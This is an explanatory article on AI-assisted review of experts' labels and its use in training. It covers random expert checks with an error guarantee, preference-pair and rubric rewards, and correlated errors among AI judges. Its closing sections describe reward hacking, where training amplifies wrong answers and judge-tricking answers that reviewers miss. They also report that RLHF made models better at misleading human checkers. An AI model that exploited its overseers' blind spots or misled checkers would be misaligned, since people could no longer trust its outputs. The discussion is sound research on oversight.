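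GPT-4o was competitive at criticising its own labels, but another model usually did better. Lin and colleagues recommend testing the available models on a small set of human-labelled examples, then using the best as the labeller and the second best as the critic. Asking the critic to reason step by step helped more consistently than asking the labeller to do so.

All six tasks have a fixed set of answers, and Lin and colleagues treat the human label as correct. But an expert's written work, such as a legal explanation, can be wrong in ways that no list of labels covers, and the colleague who reviews it may also be wrong.

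### Why some unflagged items need checking

Routing by error probability, like routing by confidence, means that nobody rechecks mistakes the model doesn't flag. In the CriticGPT study, contractors who rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique rated 6% of them poor. A developer who never looks at unflagged work can't estimate how many errors remain, and so can't measure the reviewer model's recall.

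Suppose a project has 10,000 answers. The reviewer model flags 1,000, and experts confirm errors in 300 of them. The developer also sends experts a random sample of 300 of the 9,000 unflagged answers, and the experts find errors in 6, or 2%. This suggests that about 180 unflagged answers contain errors, and that the reviewer model caught 300 of about 480 errors, a recall of about 63%. The sample is small, so the real number of errors among the unflagged answers could plausibly be from about 70 to 390.

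The experts who check the sample also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 2% of sound answers, all six "errors" could be false alarms. This matters more when errors are rare, so the developer should confirm each reported error by another method before using it to estimate recall. The experts also shouldn't know which answers the model flagged, or they may read the unflagged ones less carefully.

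The sample of unflagged answers has to be random. If experts choose answers that look odd to them, they may find more errors per hour, but the developer can't use the result to estimate how many are left. The checks also have to continue throughout the project, because a reviewer model that does well on contract law in March may do badly when the work moves to maritime law in June.

### Random expert review with an error guarantee

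*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) describes CARED, a system that uses random checks to decide how many of an AI model's labels to accept. It is for pathologists who label cell types in tissue images. A slide can contain more than 100,000 cells, and both the mix of types and their appearance vary by region, so a confidence cutoff that works in one region may fail in another.

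CARED processes about 500 cells at a time:

1. An AI model scores how well each cell matches each possible type.
2. CARED lists the types whose scores are above a cutoff. Each type has its own cutoff, based on cells that an expert has already labelled.
3. An expert labels a random 10% of the cells, however confident the model was.
4. For the other cells, CARED accepts the model's label if the list has no more than one type on it. If the list is longer, the expert chooses from it later.
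5. CARED uses the expert's labels from step 3 to adjust the cutoffs before the next batch.

The adjustment for each type of cell is

new level = old level + step size × Σ (target error rate − miss)

The sum covers the randomly chosen cells that the expert assigned to that type. A miss is 1 if the list left out the expert's label and 0 otherwise. Raising the level raises the cutoff, which makes the lists shorter.

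Suppose the target is 10%, the level is 0.10, and the expert labels 20 cells of one type. There are four misses, two more than the target. The sum is 20 × 0.10 − 4 = −2, so with a step size of 0.01, the level falls to 0.08. The cutoff falls with it, so the lists grow longer and more cells go to the expert. With no misses, the level would have risen to 0.12 and CARED could have accepted more labels automatically.

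Zhang and colleagues prove that in the long run the share of misses approaches the target for every type of cell, including among the cells outside the random sample. An accepted label can be wrong only if the list left out the right type, so the share of wrong labels can't exceed the target either. The proof relies on the random choice in step 3, which makes the expert's sample representative of each batch. It doesn't assume that later cells resemble earlier ones, or that the model is accurate. A poor model would send more cells to the expert.

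The researchers tested CARED on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, using 61,000 to 151,000 cells from each. They used labels derived from gene activity in place of an expert's. With a 10% target and 10% random review, the share of misses approached the target in most settings, though more slowly for rare types. Up to 70% of the lung cells needed no expert, but CARED accepted almost no labels for the pancreas's endocrine cells, which made up 2% of that tissue, because the model was unreliable on them.

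They also compared CARED with methods that set the cutoffs only once, from ten batches. Over 200 repetitions on the pancreas, those methods' error rates varied widely around 10%, while CARED's stayed close to it. In a smaller test with real annotations, a trained scientist labelled 1,374 cells from a colon slide, choosing the order freely. CARED received only about 137 of these labels, and its error rate stayed near the target.

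The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the 10% is a share of all the cells, not just those CARED labelled. Up to 14% of its labels could be wrong if it labels 70% of the cells, and up to half if it labels only 20%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work could directly control errors among the accepted labels. A developer also has to choose a suitable target, since accepting a 10% error rate from a model would make the data worse if experts are wrong 5% of the time.

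Experts' written answers don't fall into a fixed list of types, but a developer could adapt the method with two labels, "sound" and "contains an error". A reviewer model would score each answer, and a colleague would check a random tenth. The project would need to be large, because the guarantee applies over the long run and doesn't cover the first few hundred items. With 300 legal questions, the colleague would check only 30 answers, and if 5% of the answers contained errors, she would see one or two.

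## Turning the exchange into training data

Once an expert and a reviewer model have dealt with a piece of work, the developer has more than a corrected answer. The record also contains what the expert first wrote, what the reviewer model objected to, how she responded, and which scores or rubric lines she changed. Different parts of it can train different models:

| Record | What it can train |
|---|---|
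| The revised answer | The trained model, through fine-tuning |
| The first version and the revision, as a preference pair | A reward model, or the trained model directly |
| A flag that the expert accepted | The reviewer model, as an example of a good objection |
| A flag that she rejected, with her reason | The reviewer model, as an example of what not to flag |
| A changed score | A reward model or a grading model |
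| A changed rubric | The trained model, through reinforcement learning |

### The records from the coin example

The programming expert who approved the change-making program changed her mind after the reviewer model tried coins of 1, 3 and 4. Suppose that the model also raised a flag about a set with only 3s and 4s, and that she rejected it because the user had guaranteed a coin worth 1. The system can then store these records:

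- A corrected label: the statement "this program always uses the fewest coins" changes from true to false.
- A preference pair: for the user's request, the program that tries every coin as the first choice is better than the one that always takes the largest coin.
- A critique example: given the request and the faulty program, a good response is "With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the program pays 6 as 4, 1 and 1, but two 3s are enough."
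- A rejected flag: given the same request and program, an objection about a set without a 1 is wrong.
- A new test case: with coins of 1, 3 and 4, the amount 6 must take two coins. Software can run this test on every later program.

Not every exchange produces all of these. If the expert had kept the program and limited her comment to American coins, there would be no second program to prefer. When an expert settles a dispute by rewriting the question, as the pharmacist might with the paracetamol dose, the old and new answers respond to different prompts, so they don't make a valid pair.

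A user's edit to a model's answer can be used for training in several ways at once. The edited text is an example to imitate, the edited and original texts form a preference pair, and the amount of editing measures how bad the original was. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) prove that the best choice among the three depends on the users, the data and the model. In tests on two kinds of writing task, a method that combined them did better than any one alone.

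### Fine-tuning on the revision

Fine-tuning uses only the final answer. In the formulas that follow, x is the prompt, log is the natural logarithm, and training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. For a revised answer made up of the tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on,

loss = −[log π(t₁ | x) + log π(t₂ | x, t₁) + log π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) + …]

where π(t | …) is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading everything before it. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. It would be 0 if the model were certain of every token.

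The model learns what a good program looks like, but this loss doesn't use the faulty one. The loss also weights every token equally, so the model learns the answer's phrasing along with the correction.

### Learning from the preference pair

A reward model learns from both versions. Let y₁ be the preferred answer, y₂ the other one, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for the answer y. Then

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

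where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Here it gives the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer y₁.

Suppose the reward model was trained on many short, tidy programs that work, and it scores the faulty coin program at 1.5 and the corrected one at 0.5. The difference is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27, and the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training raises the corrected program's score and lowers the faulty one's. When the corrected program scores 1.2 and the faulty one 0.8, the difference is 0.4, σ(0.4) is 0.60, and the loss is 0.51.

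Each pair pushes the scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), which is 0.73 at the start of this example and 0.40 at the end. The push is larger when the reward model's scores are further from the pair's ranking. This is efficient when the pair is right, but it means that a mistaken pair pushes hardest when the reward model had scored the answers correctly. Suppose an expert gave in to a spurious flag and spoiled a good answer, and the reward model had correctly scored the good version 3 points higher. The mistaken pair then has a loss of 3.05 and a push of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

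Developers can use the same probability to choose what to label next. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) check their reward model against pairs that people have carefully labelled. For each pair, they search a large unverified pool for similar ones. They take eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer. If it chose the right one, they take fewer the higher the probability it gave that answer (four at 0.6, one at 0.9). AI models then label the new pairs, using human-labelled examples as a guide. After an expert accepts a flag, a developer could use this method to find other answers that might contain the same mistake.

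*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the two standard uses of preference pairs: a developer can train a reward model on them first, or update the language model with them directly. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

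r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from that copy. The best possible model satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)) + C(x)

where C(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Substituting this into the reward-model loss gives

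loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁ | x) ÷ π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) ÷ π₀(y₂ | x))])

C(x) cancels out because both answers have the same prompt, which is one reason a pair with two different prompts can't be used. At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the corrected program and halves that of the faulty one, the bracket is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

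The loss depends only on the difference in likelihood between the two answers, so it also falls if both become less likely, as long as the faulty one drops faster. This is a particular risk with experts' revisions, which may share most of their words with the first version. A developer can reduce the risk by also fine-tuning on the revision.

### Training the reviewer model on experts' verdicts

The simplest way to use accepted flags is to fine-tune the reviewer model on them. Rejected flags can help too, because an accepted and a rejected flag on the same piece of work form a preference pair. In the coin example, the flag about 1, 3 and 4 is better than the flag about 3 and 4. The developer can train the reviewer model on these pairs with DPO, or train a reward model for flags, much as OpenAI did for CriticGPT using ratings of whole critiques.

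A third option is to train a model to predict the expert's verdict:

loss = −[a log q + (1 − a) log(1 − q)]

where a is 1 if the expert accepted the flag and 0 if she rejected it, and q is the predicted probability that she would accept it. If q is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when she accepts the flag and 1.61 when she rejects it. The developer can then use q to decide which flags are worth an expert's time.

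The reviewer model also needs examples of sound work with no flag at all, so that it doesn't learn to object to everything.

Software companies already have a huge supply of verdicts, because many use AI systems to comment on proposed code changes. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 500,000 such changes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It counts a comment as useful only if the programmer later dealt with the same problem. An AI model decided which comments matched later changes, and human experts agreed with it on 85.6% of 125 decisions. The researchers suggest using the data to both rank and fine-tune AI code reviewers.

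But a programmer who ignored a comment may never have read it. In more than half of the reviewed changes, nobody did anything after the AI system's review. Zhang and colleagues removed these changes and applied two smaller filters, which left 41% of the data. They also asked experts to judge 150 comments without seeing what the programmer had done. Across 11 review tools, the share of comments that experts considered accurate correlated at 0.69 with the share that programmers acted on. This supports using programmers' reactions to compare tools, but it doesn't show that the verdict on any single comment is right.

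Programmers can also ignore comments they know to be correct. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes an automated code reviewer whose developers consider dropping a rule if its comments are accurate but programmers rarely act on them. The developers also collect likes and dislikes, but receive too few to rely on. Dropping unpopular rules makes sense for a tool people use voluntarily, but doing the same with medical training data could remove warnings that experts find tedious and patients need. A developer can avoid this by asking experts to mark each rejected flag as "wrong" or "right but not worth changing", and training the reviewer model to treat the two differently.

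### Rubric scores as rewards

A changed rubric affects the trained model through the reward for each answer it writes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which some criteria have positive weights and others, which describe faults, have negative ones:

R = [Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g)] ÷ Σ |w|

R is the reward, w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if a grading model marks the criterion as true of the answer and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and Σ over all of them. The reward is always between 0 and 1.

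Suppose the original rubric for the coin question has one criterion, "explains how the program works", with a weight of 2. The faulty and corrected programs both come with an explanation, so both score 1 and training doesn't favor either one. After the exchange, the expert adds "finds the fewest coins for any set that includes a 1" with a weight of 5, and "claims that taking the largest coin always works" with a weight of −3. An answer with the faulty program and the false claim now scores (2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.2, while a correct one scores (2 + 5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 1.

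*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic check is a special case of such a rubric, with one criterion and a weight of 1. The new test case could therefore serve as a reward by itself, but a program with a special rule for paying 6 would pass it, so the developer would need many tests like it.

### CHAI: people criticise and a model revises

The fullest published example of training on such records comes from Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CHAI, a system for writing detailed descriptions of videos. CHAI reverses the roles of expert and reviewer model. The AI model writes the draft, a trained person criticises it, and the model revises it.

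The researchers spent a year working with more than 100 video professionals, such as filmmakers and game designers, on what a description should contain. They defined about 200 visual terms. A "bird's-eye view", for example, must look straight down, so a shot from a high hill doesn't count. Each video gets five captions, covering its subjects, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera work. The process has five steps:

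1. People label the visual terms that apply to the video, such as camera shake or a change of focus.
2. A model drafts a caption from these labels and the guidelines.
3. An annotator watches the video and writes a critique of the draft, listing what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model revises the caption using the critique.
5. If the caption still contains errors, the annotator improves the critique and the model tries again.

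In one example, the draft caption described a diver's legs as bent. The annotator wrote that they stayed straight, that the diver flipped in mid-air to face the camera, and that the video then showed him underwater. The model included all three points in the revised caption.

The five captions for a video total about 405 words and took about 15 minutes. Untrained crowd workers spent about as long on 110-word descriptions, but they had no detailed guidelines, so the difference isn't due to the AI model alone.

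#### Selection, checking and pay

More than 600 people applied to be annotators. They took several rounds of exams, and those who passed labelled visual terms before they could work on captions. About 20 reached that stage. New annotators typically needed six weeks to three months of paid training, which was the project's largest cost and the main reason it stopped at about 4,000 videos.

About eight of the best annotators became checkers, who reviewed every critique and every revised caption and corrected mistakes. Annotators could see the corrections and appeal them to the researchers, who also inspected the checkers' work at random. A checker whose work had major problems had to redo the batch, and three such incidents led to suspension.

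Pay depended on accuracy. Annotators received $30 for a set of ten videos, or about $12 an hour at 15 minutes per video. They gained $5 if their accuracy was at least 90% on every task, and lost $5 to $15 if it was 70% or below on any task. Checkers received $15 to $35 per set, and earned the most for correcting the least accurate work. This rewards careful checking but also gives checkers a reason to find fault with sound captions, so the appeals and random inspections are important.

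The checks did not catch every error. One finished caption places a man "on the far left" and then another man "to his left". If both phrases refer to the picture, they can't both be right. The draft had said "to his right", but the annotator objected, and the model changed "right" to "left" while leaving "on the far left" unchanged. A reviewer model that looked for contradictions might have caught this, and Cen and colleagues suggest using stronger AI critics to help annotators in future.

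#### What each kind of training achieved

The project produced about 20,000 triplets of draft, critique and revision. The researchers set 5,000 aside for testing and used the rest to train Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They measured skill at writing captions, choosing between a draft and its revision, and writing critiques. They scored captions and critiques with BLEU-4, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference text.

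They also compared three training methods: fine-tuning, DPO, and RLHF-V, a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the words that changed between draft and revision. They used each method to train one model on captions alone and another on all the data, which also included critiques, revisions and yes-or-no judgements of whether a caption was accurate.

| Model | Captions (BLEU-4) | Chose the better caption | Critiques (BLEU-4) |
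|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 3.7 | 38.4% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2 | 62.0% | 3.0 |
| RLHF-V, captions only | 8.8 | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| DPO, captions only | 9.0 | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuning, captions only | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |
| RLHF-V, all data | 15.7 | 81.0% | 25.7 |
| DPO, all data | 15.8 | 80.8% | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning, all data | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |

Adding critiques and judgements improved all three skills with every method. The improvement in captions is more surprising than the improvement in critiques, because the added data included critiques. The full data also contained many more training examples, which may account for some of the gain.

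Fine-tuning did best, but the comparison with DPO isn't entirely fair, because the researchers updated almost all of the language model's parameters for fine-tuning and trained only a small set of added parameters for the other two methods. Style may also explain part of the lead over Gemini, since BLEU-4 measures how closely a caption's wording matches the reference, and the trained model had seen thousands of captions in the project's style. It doesn't explain the whole difference, because the trained model still led 24.1 to 9.6 when GPT-4o judged whether captions matched the reference in content.

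When the trained model wrote 16 captions for a video and picked the one it scored highest, BLEU-4 rose from 17.1 to 25.1. Having it criticise and revise a single caption 16 times raised BLEU-4 only from 16.4 to 18.0. The researchers then used the model to caption about 150,000 professional videos and fine-tuned a video generator on those captions. The generator followed detailed instructions better than one trained on captions from the original Qwen model.

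#### What happened when the critiques got worse

Cen and colleagues also tested which qualities of a critique matter. They had AI models damage the annotators' critiques in three ways, then trained on each damaged set. If the original critique is "the man is wearing black, not white", an inaccurate version says he is wearing blue, an incomplete version leaves out a correction, and an unconstructive version says only that he isn't wearing white. In the terms used for reviewer models, inaccuracy lowers precision and incompleteness lowers recall.

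| Critiques used for training | Captions (BLEU-4) | Chose the better caption | Critiques (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' critiques, checked | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Annotators' critiques, before checking | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
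| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

Inaccurate critiques did the most damage of the three. With inaccurate critiques, the model's captions were about as good as after fine-tuning on captions alone, which had scored 12.0. However, the researchers put errors into the critiques systematically, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm comes from a set in which, say, one critique in ten is wrong.

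The result for unconstructive critiques supports asking reviewer models to state the correction as well as the fault. Critiques in many older datasets often leave out the correction. The researchers estimate that about half of the critiques in OpenAI's 2022 data on summaries and questions, and about 90% of those in a dataset on video questions, don't explain how to fix the problem. They believe CHAI avoids this because the critique has to work as an instruction. If an annotator leaves out the correct colour, the model can't write it into the caption.

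### Does reviewing experts' work lead to a better model?

In a direct test, experts would all do the same kind of task, and a reviewer model would comment on a random half of their work. The developer would train two copies of one model, one on each half, and test both on questions whose answers other experts had checked without AI help. No published study seems to have done this with an AI reviewer of experts' own work, and CriticGPT's developers didn't do it for review of model output either.

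CHAI provides evidence for part of the claim, though its checkers were people rather than AI systems. The same model did much better when it trained on work that checkers had corrected, with its caption score rising from 14.8 to 18.2, so reviewing skilled people's work can improve the model that learns from it. The checkers had also reviewed the test captions, so some of the gain may come from learning their preferences. CHAI doesn't include a model trained on work that annotators did without an AI model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the human critics, the gain over training on captions alone almost disappeared, although a newer model might do better.

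The closest comparison of data made with and without AI help is in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of preference pairs in three ways, then trained a reward model on each. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of standard tests:

| How people labelled the pairs | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the conversation and the two answers alone | 71.4 | 0.4 |
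| With AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With a detailed procedure, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. However, the full procedure changed several things at once. Labellers had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code, and they followed specific guidelines for each type of task. The AI assistants answered questions and did not object to the labellers' decisions. The result shows that better-equipped labellers can produce a better reward model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI help, let alone of AI review.

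Results from older work are mixed. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers write questions about Wikipedia passages, with or without suggestions from an AI model. The researchers then trained the same question-answering model separately on 2,000 examples from each group. On questions from other datasets, the model scored 52.0 without suggestions and between 53.2 and 54.3 with them, depending on how the system chose the suggestions. On three sets of deliberately difficult questions, most of the assisted versions did slightly worse. When workers in a separate part of the study tried to write questions that would fool a model, suggestions raised the trained model's score by up to 6.1 points.

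AI help can also save time with little effect on the result. *Accurate weed detection in UAV grassland images via intelligent annotation* compares two sets of labels for drone photographs, one made entirely by people and the other drafted by AI models and verified by people. Detectors trained on the two sets scored 0.725 and 0.722 out of 1. As in the question-writing study, the AI system supplied material for people to accept or change, whereas a reviewer model looks for errors in work people have already done.

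Finding missing labels can improve a model substantially. *A quantitative analysis of the improvement provided by comprehensive annotation* reports an experiment on CT scans in which many lesions had no label. A detector trained on the original labels found 56.1% of the lesions in a fully labelled test set, while the same kind of detector trained on more complete labels found 66.0%. This is evidence for the last step of the argument, that better labels produce a better model, whether a person or an AI system finds the gaps. The test data needs review too, because the first detector seemed to find 84.3% of lesions when it was tested against the original, incomplete labels.

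### Accepted flags may reflect deference

All of these methods work better if accepted flags are usually correct. But an expert may accept a flag because she is tired, unsure or impressed by how it sounds, and the record then looks the same as if she had checked it and agreed.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in tasks where several answers are plausible. They gave 410 crowd workers different kinds of AI assistance or none, and collected more than 7,000 labels. The AI suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall mix of labels. AI models scored significantly higher when graded against these labels. A developer who saw only those scores might mistake the shift in people's answers towards the models' own for an improvement in the models.

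Deference can even cancel out the benefit of review. Suppose experts write 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. The reviewer model flags 30 of the wrong answers and 120 of the right ones, so a fifth of its flags are correct. If the experts repair 27 of the 30 wrong answers but spoil a quarter of the 120 right ones, the number of wrong answers goes from 50 to

50 − 27 + 30 = 53

The experts accepted 57 flags and the review looked productive, but the data got slightly worse. If they had made only a tenth of the right answers wrong, 35 wrong answers would remain. The developer can't distinguish these cases using only the number of accepted flags.

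Developers can measure deference by mixing a few deliberately false flags into the real ones, after warning experts that some flags will be false. If an expert accepts 5 of 20 false flags, the developer should treat her other acceptances with caution. The developer must also restore the original answers she changed because of false flags before training on them. To guard against deference, the developer can keep a flag as a training example only when something besides her acceptance supports it, such as a test, a source or a colleague who judged the answer without seeing the flag. The coin flag would qualify because software can confirm it. For a flag about the tone of a letter to a patient, a colleague's view may be the only check available.

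### The reviewer model's wording may enter the text

An expert who rightly accepts a flag can still weaken the training data by copying the flag's wording, much as one referee in the ICLR trial copied the AI system's questions. Fine-tuning trains the model on every token, so the copied wording affects the model as much as the correction does.

CHAI makes this trade-off by design. The model writes all the final text, so the captions avoid typos and clumsy grammar but retain the model's habits. The draft about the diver ended by drawing attention to his "athletic form and the precision of his dive". The guidelines rule out subjective comments like this, but the annotator corrected only the facts, so the model's phrase stayed in the finished caption.

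A related problem is that preference pairs can teach a model to overuse phrases the reviewer model suggests. Suppose the reviewer model often suggests adding "consult a professional before acting", and experts put the sentence into many of their revisions. The phrase will appear mostly in preferred answers, so a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding the phrase itself. The trained model may then add it everywhere. Methods such as RLHF-V could make this worse because they give extra weight to the words that changed, which are the ones most likely to come from the reviewer model.

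Developers can limit the copying by having the reviewer model point to a counterexample or a source without offering replacement text. This is consistent with the finding that critiques should explain the fix, because a flag can give the right fact and let the expert write the sentence. Software can also compare each revision with the flag and prompt the expert to rephrase long matching passages. For preference pairs, developers can rewrite both versions in the same style before training, as long as someone checks that the rewriting hasn't changed their meaning.

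## Shared errors and training against the reviewer

A developer usually gives every expert on a project the same reviewer model. If that model is wrong about a subject, it may raise the same wrong objection with every expert who writes on it, and it will not flag mistakes that follow from the same error. Human experts make mistakes too, but they tend to make different ones, so a project can reduce them by having several people judge each item.

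### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

Suppose that five raters each judge an item wrongly 20% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

Now suppose that one reviewer model advises all five and misleads them all on 10% of items. The majority is always wrong on those items and wrong 5.8% of the time on the rest, which makes 15.2% overall. The table shows what happens as the number of raters grows:

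| Raters | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, reviewer misleads everyone on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

Adding raters eliminates almost all the independent errors, but the last column stays at or above 10%. Agreement between raters also becomes misleading. When all five agree, they are wrong 0.1% of the time without the reviewer model and 25% of the time with it. The calculation leaves out any errors the model prevents on the other 90% of items, but even if it prevented all of them, the five raters would make more errors with the model than without it.

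Scattered errors also do less harm to a reward model than shared ones. Suppose 20% of the preference pairs of some type have the wrong answer marked as better. The reward model's loss is lowest when it gives the better answer an 80% chance of being preferred, which means scoring it log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 points higher, so the ranking is still right. But if a reviewer model persuades experts to mark the worse answer as better in 90% of comparisons about, say, children's doses, the loss is lowest when the better answer scores 2.20 points lower, since log(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = −2.20. The reward model then learns to score the worse answer higher, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

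### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

A reviewer model that comes from the same family as the trained model has learned from much of the same text, so the trained model's mistakes may look right to it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this problem with a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It builds on the following formula:

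similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

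In one study, nine models judged other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since a good judge resembles other good models. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. For example, the largest Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

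Goel and colleagues also found that stronger models fine-tuned on weaker models' labels improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Labels from a weaker model with different knowledge can give the stronger model information it lacks.

Using a reviewer model from another developer may help less than these results seem to suggest. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one test, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33%, because each question had three wrong options. Having the same developer was associated with only about 2 percentage points more agreement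 on that test and 7 on another.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to choose the better of two answers, and each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In a comparison that added three Gemini models, errors were about as correlated between developers (0.42) as between the Gemini models (0.40). The researchers convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

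independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth 1.4. The result approaches 1 ÷ ρ as the group grows, so even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than two. In a separate group of ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each, the correlation was 0.21 and the ten were worth 3.5.

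Strong and weak models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07). A group of six strong and five weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, about safety, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Weak judges add different errors but also more of them, so a developer has to test each combination.

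The correlation of 0.56 may partly come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose three judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of items, and 4% of the key is wrong. Each judge will appear wrong about 8% of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46, even though their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key hardly changed the correlation for their ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors of their own that a few bad labels made little difference.

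Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and specialised decision models misapply rubrics in the same places, even when the developer pays for a higher tier. Possible causes include reading criteria too literally, giving top marks too rarely, and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

A reviewer model from another developer is still worth trying. In ACT, another model usually criticised GPT-4o's labels better than GPT-4o did. But a check whose errors have a different cause is more useful. Examples are running the code and asking an expert who hasn't seen the reviewer model's flags.

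### How training exploits what the reviewer misses

Training makes shared errors worse. When labels depend on a reviewer model, answers with flaws it catches get low scores, while answers with flaws that both it and the expert miss can get high scores. The trained model will therefore produce more of the flaws that both miss, without any intention to deceive.

The formula for the best possible model under RLHF, which appeared earlier in the derivation of DPO, shows how strong this effect can be. It implies that

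π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β)

so training multiplies the probability of each answer by a number that grows rapidly with its score. Suppose that a model gives a sound answer 95% of the time and a confident but wrong one 5% of the time, and that the wrong one scores 1 point higher because nobody notices the mistake and it sounds more certain. If β is 0.5, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and its share goes from 5% to 28%. If β is 0.25, its share reaches 74%. If both answers had the same score, the share would stay at 5%. An overlooked flaw therefore spreads only if it comes with a higher score than the alternatives.

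The model must also produce the flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that testing the judge alone shows which bad answers it accepts, but not how often a model will write them. Of 174,760 answers from one model before training, only 19 fit any of 14 known ways of tricking a judge.

Even a rare trick can spread, especially on hard questions. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt and weights each one by

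(reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If four of eight answers earn a point, each of the four gets a weight of 1. If only one of the eight earns a point, and it does so with a trick, it gets a weight of 2.6. On a question that the model can't yet answer properly, training may reward only the trick.

### Evidence from ratings, rubrics and critics

An early experiment with human judges suggested that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer. After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers, often with confidence.

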